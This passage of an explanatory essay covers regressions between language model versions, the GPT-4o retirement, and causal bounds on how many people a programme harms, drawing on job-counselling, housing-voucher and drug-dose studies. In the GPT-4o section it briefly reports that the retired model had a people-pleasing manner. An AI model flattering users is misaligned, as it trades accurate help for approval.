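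If we could predict which answers an update would make worse, we could send those questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs. The simplest is the new model's *confidence*, which is the probability it gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. Others compare the two models, such as *likelihood drift*, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one.

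Each warning sign is scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that didn't flip. Guessing scores 50%. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence scored between 82% and 85%. Confidence was also usually enough on GSM8K. On MATH, adding likelihood drift raised the score by 5 to 8 points for three of the five updates. Comparisons between models helped most often on code, where a program can look fluent and probable throughout and still fail because of one line.

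No warning sign worked best in every case, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Flips weren't just the questions the old model had found hard. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, at 74% to 84%, but less well on MBPP, at 48% to 70%.

These figures apply only when we already know which answers the old model got right, which a developer usually doesn't know for live questions. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 59% to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong, which aren't flips.

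Sheng and Lu then ranked the questions by risk and sent the riskiest 10% back to the old model. They highlight three cases:

| Update and test | Flips repaired using a comparison between models | Flips repaired using new-model confidence | Change in accuracy using the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
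| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing 10% of questions at random would repair about 10% of flips, so the comparisons found flips better than chance. But going back to the old model also loses positive flips. Only the Gemma case had a clear net gain, and its 1.8 points amount to about three problems on a test of 164. Sheng and Lu also picked the warning signs after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

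All the models in the study have open weights and about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used a separate reasoning phase before answering. Today's leading models are much larger and usually reason first, so their flip rates could be quite different. Outsiders can't easily repeat the full analysis on closed models, because it requires token probabilities and other internal data that companies don't normally release.

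### Flips that would happen anyway

Some flips would appear even between two independent runs of the same model, as they did for the baseline that succeeded half the time. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each prompt correctly, the first run is right and the second wrong on $0.7 \times 0.3$, or 21%, of prompts. That is 30% of the prompts the first run got right.

The 21% depends on how the errors are spread across prompts. A model that is always right on 70% of prompts and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy, but rerunning it produces no flips. If a model is right on prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected flip rate between two independent runs is the average of $p_i(1 - p_i)$. For a model with 70% accuracy, this average is at most 21%, which occurs when every $p_i$ is 0.7. An evaluator therefore needs to rerun the old model to learn how many flips to expect without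 an update. Sharing random noise between the two runs, as in the coupled evaluations described earlier, would remove all of these flips.

Greedy decoding also removes flips between reruns, but its choice between two almost equally probable options is still arbitrary, because a tiny change to the model can reverse their order. Yan and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers. They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images one was right and the other was wrong. If those images split evenly, replacing one network with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of the test set, with no gain in accuracy.

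Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces flips. The flip rate was 6.4% between two single networks of a smaller design and 1.7% between two averaged groups of 16 such networks. Part of the drop came from better accuracy, though flips fell faster than errors did. But running 16 models for every request is too expensive for most services.

### Ten answers to every question

Asking each model the same question many times is a more direct way to separate real change from noise. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) does this using the *Reliable Change Index*, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than the test's imprecision would explain. Here each question takes the place of a patient, and each generated answer is one measurement.

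The study used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, all at about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each question ten times with random sampling, for a total of 80,000 answers. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of right answers to one question, the index is

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}.$$

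SEM is a model's *standard error of measurement*, which Cacioli estimates from how well five of the ten answers to each question agree with the other five. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The Qwen update raised accuracy from 44.9% to 47.7%. By this test, 306 questions reliably improved, 254 reliably got worse and the other 1,440 didn't reliably change, so the overall gain came from a surplus of only 52 questions. The share that got worse, like the flip rate, depends heavily on the denominator. Many of the unchanged questions were ones that both models always got right or always got wrong, and when Cacioli excludes these, the share that got worse rises from 12.7% to 39.0%.

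The word "reliable" is too strong for some of these changes. In both updates, a difference of two right answers out of ten is enough for a change to count as reliable. But if a model gets a question right exactly half the time, two batches of ten answers from that same model will differ by two or more right answers about 50% of the time. The index doesn't account for this because it uses one standard error for every question, though answers vary most on questions of middling difficulty. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification and reports finding even more change with separate standard errors for different levels of difficulty.

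The large changes are much less likely to be due to chance. Among Qwen questions that reliably changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten. Even in the noisiest case, two batches from an unchanged model would differ by that amount on fewer than one in 10,000 questions.

Cacioli also shuffled the labels "old" and "new" to see how many changes in one direction chance might produce. The upper limit for Qwen was 299. The 306 improvements exceeded it and the 254 deteriorations didn't, so Cacioli describes the number of deteriorations as within what shuffling could produce. But the 254 deteriorations weren't necessarily noise. Keeping all 560 changes and tossing a fair coin for the direction of each gives almost the same limit. The test therefore seems to check whether one direction is more common than the other, and an improved model should have fewer deteriorations than improvements.

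The Llama results need more caution because the counts conflict. Cacioli reports reliable change in 21.3% of all 2,000 questions (426) but also in 62.1% of a subset of 952 (591), and a subset can't contain more changed questions than the whole set.

It is not even clear whether the Llama update raised or lowered accuracy. Cacioli found that accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while Sheng and Lu, who used greedy decoding and a different selection of MMLU-Pro questions, found that it fell by 0.6 points. The results also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 had more deteriorations than improvements in physics, and Qwen3 had more in law, although each model improved in the other three subjects. A lawyer who switched to Qwen3 because of its better average could well have got worse answers.

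Cacioli compared the ten-answer method with greedy decoding for the Llama update. Of the 329 questions that changed between right and wrong under greedy decoding, a quarter showed no reliable change over ten answers. Of the 425 that reliably changed over ten answers, 42% didn't flip under greedy decoding. For instance, a model can go from ten right answers out of ten to six while the right answer remains the most probable one. Greedy counts like Sheng and Lu's therefore include some trivial changes and miss some substantial ones. Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question, which takes little compute and is better than one. Three answers are enough to compare models over a whole test, but too few to establish that a model got worse at a particular question of middling difficulty.

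### Users who wanted the old model back

A flip on a test matters less if the user can go back to the old model. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that people learn what a model can do and how to work around its mistakes. For this reason, the researchers also count cases where one wrong answer replaces another, even though these changes don't affect the accuracy score.

OpenAI ran into this problem in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After strong objections, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

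The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Developers could still use the model through the API, which lets other software send requests to it. A few days before the deadline, the *Fortune* article *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own replacements.

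OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, removing the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations got more flexibility than individual users. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets companies and universities keep using selected older models for a transition period.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, The Decoder reported. That figure doesn't measure how much those users lost. It may also understate demand, because only paying subscribers could choose their model at the time, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of them couldn't have chosen GPT-4o.

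Many of the users who objected seem to have missed the older model's manner, which The Decoder describes as people-pleasing. Their objections don't show that GPT-5 gave them less accurate answers, and a user can prefer a flattering model without being better served by it. But even if GPT-5 had beaten GPT-4o on every accuracy test, these users could still have been left with a model they liked less. Keeping both models available let them avoid that loss without taking GPT-5 away from anyone else, though OpenAI had to keep running an extra model.

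## Job counselling in France: how many people a better programme may harm

A developer can give the old and the new model the same question and compare the answers. This usually isn't possible with people. Someone who gets one kind of job counselling can't go back to the day they became unemployed and try another. Switching one person between the two kinds, as N-of-1 trials do with patients' treatments, wouldn't work either, because someone who has found a job is no longer at the starting point.

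We see each person's outcome under only one programme. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and a larger or better-run experiment doesn't solve it.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

On Kallus's website, where the click rate is 50% under either design, each user must be one of four types. Very different mixtures of these types fit the two click rates:

| Population | Click on both designs | Click on neither | Click only on the old | Click only on the new |
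|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

An A/B test shows the old design to a random half of users and the new one to the rest. In all three populations, each half has a click rate of 50%. We couldn't tell the populations apart even with a billion users, which would let us measure both rates almost perfectly. Yet the new design makes 0% of users worse off in the first population, 25% in the second and 50% in the third.

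Kallus proves that we can determine the exact share of people harmed only if, for almost every kind of person we can distinguish, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options, which is unusual. For example, if every user over 60 clicks when shown the old design, then those who don't click when shown the new one were put off by it, and we can count them. Otherwise, we can determine only a range for the share.

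### Three kinds of help

*Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) analyses a large experiment on job counselling that France ran in 2007. When eligible people registered as unemployed at one of 216 local offices, a computer program assigned them at random to one of three kinds of help. Under the standard service, each adviser had about 120 job seekers and met them monthly. In the two intensive programmes, each adviser had at most 40 and offered them weekly meetings for six months. The public employment service ran one intensive programme and private firms ran the other. People assigned to an intensive programme could turn it down and get the standard service instead, and most did.

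| Assigned to | People | Entered the intensive programme | Left the unemployment register for a job within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard service | 4,565 | | 23.0% |
| Private counselling | 36,027 | 43% | 24.8% |
| Public counselling | 3,385 | 32% | 26.2% |

For the two intensive programmes, the percentages in the last column are the rate under the standard service plus the estimated effects of 1.8 and 3.2 points. These effects are averages over everyone assigned to a programme, including those who declined it. Among people who entered, the estimated effects were larger, at 4.5 points for private counselling and 10.2 for public.

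Private counselling was also far more expensive. Depending on the region, firms could earn between €3,000 and €3,947 for each person they placed in a lasting job, while the public programme cost about €657 per person. Firms got 30% of the maximum payment just for enrolling someone. Behaghel and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the firms put less effort into helping the people with the best chances of finding work.

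Suppose a government that currently offers private counselling considers switching everyone to public counselling. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) estimates that the switch raises re-employment by 1.22 percentage points, from about 25% to 26%. For a yes-or-no outcome, that increase is first-order dominance. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 2.8 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that public counselling is better. On two other measures of employment, which also count some jobs held by people still on the register, Behaghel and colleagues found gaps of only 0.4 and 0.2 points.

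The evidence for dominance is stronger when we compare either intensive programme with the standard service, since both estimated effects are statistically significant.

If we take the rates of 25% and 26% at face value, the yes-or-no bounds from the ten-episode example imply that the switch makes between 0% and 25% of people worse off.

### How a losing group raises the lower limit

We can narrow the range by using what we know about people before they enter a programme, such as their age, education and work history. Statisticians call these characteristics *covariates*. Write $p_{\text{old}}(X)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(X)$ for the success rates among people with characteristics $X$. Kallus applies the yes-or-no bounds within each group and averages the results:

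$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_{\text{old}}(X) - p_{\text{new}}(X),\, 0)\big] \;\le\; P(\text{worse off}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(p_{\text{old}}(X),\, 1 - p_{\text{new}}(X))\big].$$

These bounds are sharp, like the ones without covariates.

In an example with invented numbers, half of job seekers are unemployed for the first time and the other half have been unemployed before.

| Group | Find work with private counselling | Find work with public counselling | Smallest share made worse off | Largest share made worse off |
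|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 20% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Unemployed before | 30% | 24% | 6% | 30% |
| Everyone, from overall rates only | 25% | 27% | 0% | 25% |
| Everyone, averaging the groups | 25% | 27% | 3% | 25% |

Of every 100 people who have been unemployed before, 30 would find work with private counselling and 24 with public counselling. Even if all 24 are among the 30, the other six would find work only with private counselling. People who have been unemployed before make up half of all job seekers, so switching from private to public counselling harms at least 3% of the total. The gains among first-time job seekers more than offset this loss in the average, but they go to different people and so don't reduce the number harmed.

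The lower limit rises above zero only when some group has a negative average effect. The upper limit doesn't change in this example. It would fall only if the two success rates in some group added up to more than 100%, which is unlikely when only about a quarter of people find work. The gap between the limits is the average, over groups, of the smallest of the four success and failure rates under the two programmes. Here the smallest rate is 20% in one group and 24% in the other, so the gap is 22 points.

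Covariates narrow the range much more when outcomes are more predictable. When Kallus simulated users who became steadily easier to predict, the range shrank from 0–50% to exactly 25%.

### Harm from a programme that helps on average

For the French data, Kallus used the characteristics that Behaghel and colleagues had recorded before assignment, including education, age, number of children, work experience, region, target wage and the reason for unemployment. Without them, the lower limit on the share harmed was zero for each of these three changes:

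- from the standard service to private counselling
- from the standard service to public counselling
- from private to public counselling

With them, all three lower limits were above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The results for the two changes from the standard service are more striking because the evidence for an average benefit is better there. Both changes offered people extra help that they could refuse, and some people who would have found a job within six months without the offer did not do so with it.

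The subgroup results of Behaghel and colleagues suggest how this might happen. The private programme raised re-employment by an estimated 13.5 points among participants under 30, but the estimate for those aged 30 to 44 was −4.0 points. With a standard error of 3.2, the second estimate could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that private counselling hurts people in that age group. Kallus's method combines many characteristics instead of relying on age alone.

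Searching through many groups can produce false alarms, because some group will usually do badly by luck. To guard against this, Kallus divides the sample into parts, fits a statistical model to most of the data to identify the people a change seems to hurt, and then measures the average effect on such people in the part left out. If the model identifies the wrong people, their average loss tends to be smaller than that of the right group, so in large samples the lower limit understates the harm.

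The lower limit can also be above zero but very small. *Treatment Effect Risk* ranks job seekers by the predicted effect of moving from private to public counselling. Among the 56% with the worst predictions, the average effect was negative at 90% confidence. Only about 25% of people had a job to lose, so the move can't have harmed all of the 56%. If the average loss among the 56% were 2 percentage points, for example, that would prove harm to only 1.1% of all job seekers.

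The result also depends on which characteristics the researchers measured. Kallus found no significant risk when repeating the analysis with only four characteristics (age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region). The people and the programmes were the same, so a lower limit of zero is no evidence that a change is harmless. It may mean that nobody recorded the characteristics that distinguish the people the change helps from those it harms.

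### Who they are

None of this identifies the people harmed. In the invented example, 30 of every 100 people who had been unemployed before find work with private counselling, and at least six of those 30 would not have found it with public counselling. The rest would have found work either way, and nothing in the records separates the two groups. Some first-time job seekers may also be harmed, even though the average effect for them is positive.

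Kallus suggests first describing the groups for which the average effect is negative. Such a description can be useful even if it doesn't name individuals. If first-time job seekers switch to public counselling and everyone else stays with private, 30% find work overall, compared with 27% if everyone switches. The largest possible share made worse off falls from 25% to 10%, because half the people keep the programme they had. The smallest possible share falls to zero.

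If a plan gives each group the programme that works better for that group, the data can never prove that anyone got the wrong one, though it is usually possible that many people did. Such plans can also be impractical, or unacceptable if they sort people by characteristics like national origin.

The bounds also leave out harm to other job seekers. They assume that one person's programme doesn't affect another person's outcome, but job seekers compete for the same vacancies. If counselling helps one person get a job that another would have had, the second person is worse off. Comparing the two can then make counselling look better than it is, because they are in the same local labour market. Behaghel and colleagues cite later research by Crépon and others on this displacement.

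### A gain at the tenth percentile

Employment is a yes-or-no outcome, but programmes also affect graded outcomes such as earnings, and there economists often report *quantile treatment effects*. The effect at level $q$ is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(q) - Q_{\text{old}}(q),$$

the difference between the same quantile of the two distributions. Suppose the tenth percentile of monthly earnings is €600 under the old programme and €650 under the new one. The quantile treatment effect at that level is €50, and a randomised trial can estimate it without any special assumptions.

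The tenth percentile of earnings is €50 higher under the new programme, but the person there gains €50 only if people keep the same rank under both programmes. Economists call this assumption *rank preservation*. Without it, the person at the tenth percentile under the new programme might have earned €1,500 under the old one.

Heckman, Smith and Clements drew attention to the general problem in a 1997 article on evaluating social programmes. *Uniform inference for value functions* (2019) cites their work for the point that features of the distribution of individual effects, beyond the average, can't be determined without substantial restrictions on how the two outcomes are related. Rank preservation is a very strong restriction of this kind.

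*Treatment Effect Risk* gives an example of how much the harm can depend on the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two programmes. Outcomes under each programme follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation can take any value. The new programme's average is half a standard deviation higher. The table gives the average effect on the tenth of people for whom the change is worst.

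| Correlation between a person's two outcomes | Quantile treatment effect at every level | Average effect on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ranks preserved) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| −1 (ranks reversed) | +0.5 | −3.0 |

The new programme dominates the old one in every row, and a trial would give the same results for all of them. Even with a correlation of 0.9, where people nearly keep their ranks, the worst-affected tenth loses about a third of a standard deviation on average.

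We can partly check rank preservation. If people kept their ranks, the lowest tenth of earners under each programme in a trial should have a similar mix of ages and education. A clear difference would refute the assumption, but a similar mix wouldn't confirm it, because people of the same age and education can trade ranks.

The French results give a refutation of this type. When the outcome is yes or no and ranks are preserved, everyone who would have succeeded before still succeeds under a programme with a higher success rate, so the programme harms nobody. Public counselling had a higher success rate than the standard service, but the lower limit on the share of people it harmed was above zero. If both findings are right, some people must have changed ranks.

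Imbens and Wooldridge, whom Kallus quotes, defend quantile treatment effects. They accept that these effects aren't quantiles of individual gains and losses, but argue that a policymaker should choose according to preferences over the two overall distributions. Kallus replies that this treats the policymaker as someone choosing between two lotteries, when we should worry about the people who live with the outcomes. They disagree about what policy should aim at, so more data on earnings wouldn't settle the matter.

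### Harm that cancels out along the way

A programme can affect someone in more than one way, and a loss through one route may cancel a gain through another. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides the share of people made worse off according to the route through which the harm occurs. It applies this method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered low-income families housing vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. A voucher might affect an adult's mental health *indirectly*, by changing how poor a neighbourhood they live in, or *directly*, meaning in any other way.

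Write $Y(a, m)$ for a person's mental health, where $a$ is 1 with a voucher offer and 0 without one, and $m$ is the level of neighbourhood poverty. $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ are the levels the person would experience with and without the offer. The shares harmed directly and indirectly are

$$P\big(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0))\big) \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0))\big).$$

The first compares having the offer with not having it, with poverty held at its no-voucher level. The second keeps the offer and changes only poverty. The total share compares the starting point, $Y(0, M(0))$, with the end point, $Y(1, M(1))$.

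These shares don't add up. Put in terms of vouchers, their example has two groups of equal size:

| Group | No voucher | Voucher, poverty unchanged | Voucher, poverty changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good health | Poor health | Good health |
| Second | Poor health | Good health | Poor health |

Perhaps people in the first group suffer from the upheaval of moving but recover in a better neighbourhood, while those in the second like the new home but feel isolated in the new area. Everyone's health ends up as it was before the move, so the total share harmed is zero. But the direct route harms half of them and the indirect route harms the other half. The total share alone would give a planner no reason to look for these harms, but a planner who knew about them could try to reduce the upheaval for the first group and the isolation for the second, and both groups could end up in good health.

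In the real experiment, earlier studies had found that the vouchers improved adults' mental health on average. Yan, Frauen and colleagues estimate the following ranges for the share harmed, using each person's characteristics from before the offer:

| Route | Estimated range | Range after allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Indirect | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
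| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

They conclude that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. The figure counts any increase in a psychological distress score, however slight, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of adults became ill.

There are also reasons to be careful with the number. The direct and total ranges are surprisingly narrow. Ranges this narrow would require the characteristics recorded beforehand to predict very well how distressed each person would be with and without a voucher. A simpler method, applied to the same data, puts the total between 13% and 64%. In simulations where the correct limits were known, the new method was usually closer to them than the simpler one, but the researchers designed those simulations. It would be good for another team to reproduce the result.

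Splitting the harm by route also requires an assumption that estimating the total doesn't. The experiment assigned vouchers at random, but families then chose where to live. The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same voucher offer, the level of poverty in the neighbourhood where they ended up is unrelated to how well they would have coped with it. This could fail if, for instance, more resilient people were also better at finding a home in a good area. Even if the assumption holds, the indirect share could be almost anything, so a housing agency can't use the experiment to work out how many people the change of neighbourhood itself made worse off.

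## Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Even if we knew exactly how many people a job programme harmed, we would still have to decide how much benefit to give up in order to harm fewer of them. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) propose a way to make that trade-off and introduce it with a medical example.

A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The two treatments therefore have the same distribution of outcomes, and each first-order stochastically dominates no treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors still favour the gentle treatment, because the risky one kills some patients who would have lived without treatment.

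They count those patients by assuming three hidden traits that occur independently. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment. Forty percent are resistant to the gentle treatment, and 20% are allergic to the risky one. A patient recovers on the gentle treatment if they are robust or not resistant, and on the risky treatment if they are not allergic.

| Option | Recover | Die, but would have lived untreated | Live, but would have died untreated |
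|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gentle | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Risky | 80% | 10% | 40% |

The 10% in the last row are the patients who are both robust and allergic (0.5 × 0.2). This figure depends on robustness and the allergy being independent. If only people too weak to recover by themselves had the allergy, the risky treatment would harm nobody, and if only robust people had it, the treatment would harm 20%. A trial would give the same recovery rates in all three cases, for the same reasons as in the job counselling example.

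### From a death to an amount of harm

The definition needs a *structural causal model*, a utility function and a *default action*. The model is a set of equations that computes the outcome from the action, the person's known circumstances and some hidden factors, which here are the three traits. The utility function is that of the person affected, here 1 for recovery and 0 for death. The default action, written $\bar a$, is what we compare the chosen action with, here no treatment.

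Suppose a patient dies after the risky treatment. We first work out what the death reveals about the hidden traits: the patient was allergic, but may or may not have been robust. We then run the model again with the same traits and the default action. There is a 50% chance that the patient would have recovered, so the harm is 0.5. In general, the *counterfactual harm* of action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$ is

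$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\} \,\big|\, a,x,y\big],$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default would have produced. Since 20% of patients die and each death counts as 0.5, the expected harm of the risky treatment is 0.1. This is the average shortfall from the ten-episode example, with the causal model supplying the pairing.

Benefit is defined in the same way, with the two utilities swapped. The gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for the gentle treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the risky one. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues change that by subtracting harm a second time:

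$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda\, h(a,x,y).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *harm aversion*. It takes $1 + \lambda$ units of expected benefit to offset one unit of expected harm. The gentle treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ favours the gentle treatment.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the extra $10 leaves the variance unchanged. If its risk aversion is high enough, it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant never cancels, but it may still take large risks. Multiplying by 20 raises the expected return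 by $1,900 and causes an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant prefers the safe trade only when its harm aversion, $\lambda$, is above about 12. At $\lambda = 10$, it would still multiply the investment by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

### Objectives that leave out what would have happened

Most machine learning trains a system to maximise an average score that depends on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call this a *factual* objective, because it doesn't refer to what would have happened otherwise. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that maximising the objective leads to strictly harmful actions, even if the system retrains after the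 change.

Swapping the effects of the two treatments shows why. Suppose a developer notices the problem with the risky treatment and gives deaths that follow it a larger penalty. The system then correctly chooses the gentle treatment. Now suppose that in another population, the treatment we called gentle kills the 20% who are allergic to it, while the other harms nobody. Both still have an 80% recovery rate, so every factual objective has the same averages as before and leads to the same choice, which is now the harmful one. Retraining doesn't help because the data haven't changed.

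The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends enough on the outcome that, for the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any of the others. This assumption fails only in odd cases, such as a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated. Taken literally, the theorem also has a trivial exception. An objective that rewards only the default action never leads to a strictly harmful choice, because the default does no harm compared with itself.

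A harm-penalised objective avoids strictly harmful actions in both populations, but only if the system knows which population it is dealing with, and it can't work that out from recovery rates. Richens and colleagues assume that the system knows the structural causal model. In practice, much of that knowledge would have to come from other sources, such as post-mortems that distinguish allergic reactions from the disease. The theorem shows that outcome data and a clever reward aren't enough.

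### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to the results of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default was a dose of zero and side effects were left out, so a patient counts as harmed only if their symptoms improve less with the drug than they would have without it.

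The dose with the best average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near its peak, the average improvement hardly changes with dose, but expected harm climbs steeply, so giving up 0.2% of the average improvement cut expected harm by half, and giving up 2% cut it by 90%. These reductions are relative, so if the expected harm was very small to begin with, the absolute reduction is very small too. The figures also depend on the model's assumption about which part of a patient's outcome would have been the same at another dose.

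A penalty on variance would have lowered the dose too, because results vary more at higher doses. But Richens and colleagues describe a change after which untreated patients' results vary widely and the drug reduces that variation. Penalising variance then leads to a dose with a lower average improvement and more harm.

### Harm compared with what?

The harm figures for the two treatments change completely if we choose another default. The table uses the same three independent traits throughout.

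| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by the gentle treatment | Harmed by the risky treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Gentle | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Risky | 40% | 16% | 0% |

Suppose two hospitals each take their own standard treatment as the default. At the hospital that uses the risky treatment, switching to the gentle one would harm 16% of patients and benefit another 16%, so any positive harm aversion would be a reason not to switch. The hospital that uses the gentle treatment would refuse to switch to the risky one for the same reason. A harm penalty therefore favors whichever treatment is already in use, if we choose that treatment as the default.

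Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise a related objection in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, which seems plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply that the action was harmless or right. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient probably wants a comparison with no drug, while someone who asks whether the doctor was negligent wants a comparison with standard care.

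Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead, which is roughly how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes this outcome rather than a better one that another action could have caused. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. People can still disagree about the default utility, but Beckers and colleagues consider that a strength of the definition because it makes clear what the disagreement is about.

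In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a later version of their theory and count 16% of patients as harmed by the gentle treatment and 20% by the risky one. Richens and colleagues count 0% and 10%. Both of the higher figures follow from the patients' hidden traits. Of the 20% who die on the gentle treatment, four fifths aren't allergic and would have lived on the risky one. These people make up 16% of all patients. Richens and colleagues would say that the gentle treatment failed to benefit them. That is closer to how doctors usually describe a drug that works less well than another, though a patient's family might see little difference between harm and a failure to benefit.

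The 20% for the risky treatment includes everyone it kills, even the 4% who would have died whatever the doctor did. To include that 4%, Beckers and colleagues rely on a theory of causation designed for cases in which one cause produces an outcome before another can. If a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still harmed him. A simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened misses this harm, so Richens and colleagues add a version of their definition that follows only some of the causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever picks the paths can then pick them to get the answer they want.

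Richens and colleagues reply that the rival theory counts too many acts as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning within sight of two enemy snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The rival theory lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the theory implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

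### The price of never doing harm

When the two treatments have equal recovery rates, choosing the one that avoids harm doesn't reduce the number of patients who recover. Suppose instead that the risky treatment cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. It then saves five more patients in every hundred than the gentle treatment, but 7.5% of all patients die from it who would have recovered untreated. A strict rule against doing harm forbids the risky treatment, so five more patients in every hundred die.

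With a harm penalty and no treatment as the default, the gentle treatment scores 0.8 and the improved risky one $0.85 - 0.075\lambda$. The gentle treatment wins when

$$\lambda > \frac{0.05}{0.075} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

At the threshold of two thirds, a death the treatment causes counts as much as one and two thirds lives it saves. This threshold again assumes that the traits are independent. If everyone with the allergy were robust, the harm would be 15% and the threshold would fall to one third. If nobody with the allergy were robust, the treatment would do no harm and would be the better choice at any $\lambda$.

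The strict rule leads to more avoidable deaths as the risky treatment improves. If the treatment cured 99% of patients and killed 1%, 0.5% of patients would still die who would have lived untreated. The rule would therefore still require the gentle treatment, which would result in 19 more deaths per hundred patients. A large finite weight on harm can have the same effect. With the harm aversion of 100 from the dose experiment, the risky treatment scores 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.5 for leaving everyone untreated. A weight that suits small differences in symptoms may be absurdly high when the harm is death.

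Defenders of the version that cures 85% object that the rule seems to protect patients from something they all want. Nobody knows in advance which patients are robust, resistant or allergic, so each patient is choosing between an 85% and an 80% chance of survival, and anyone who wants to live would choose the higher one.

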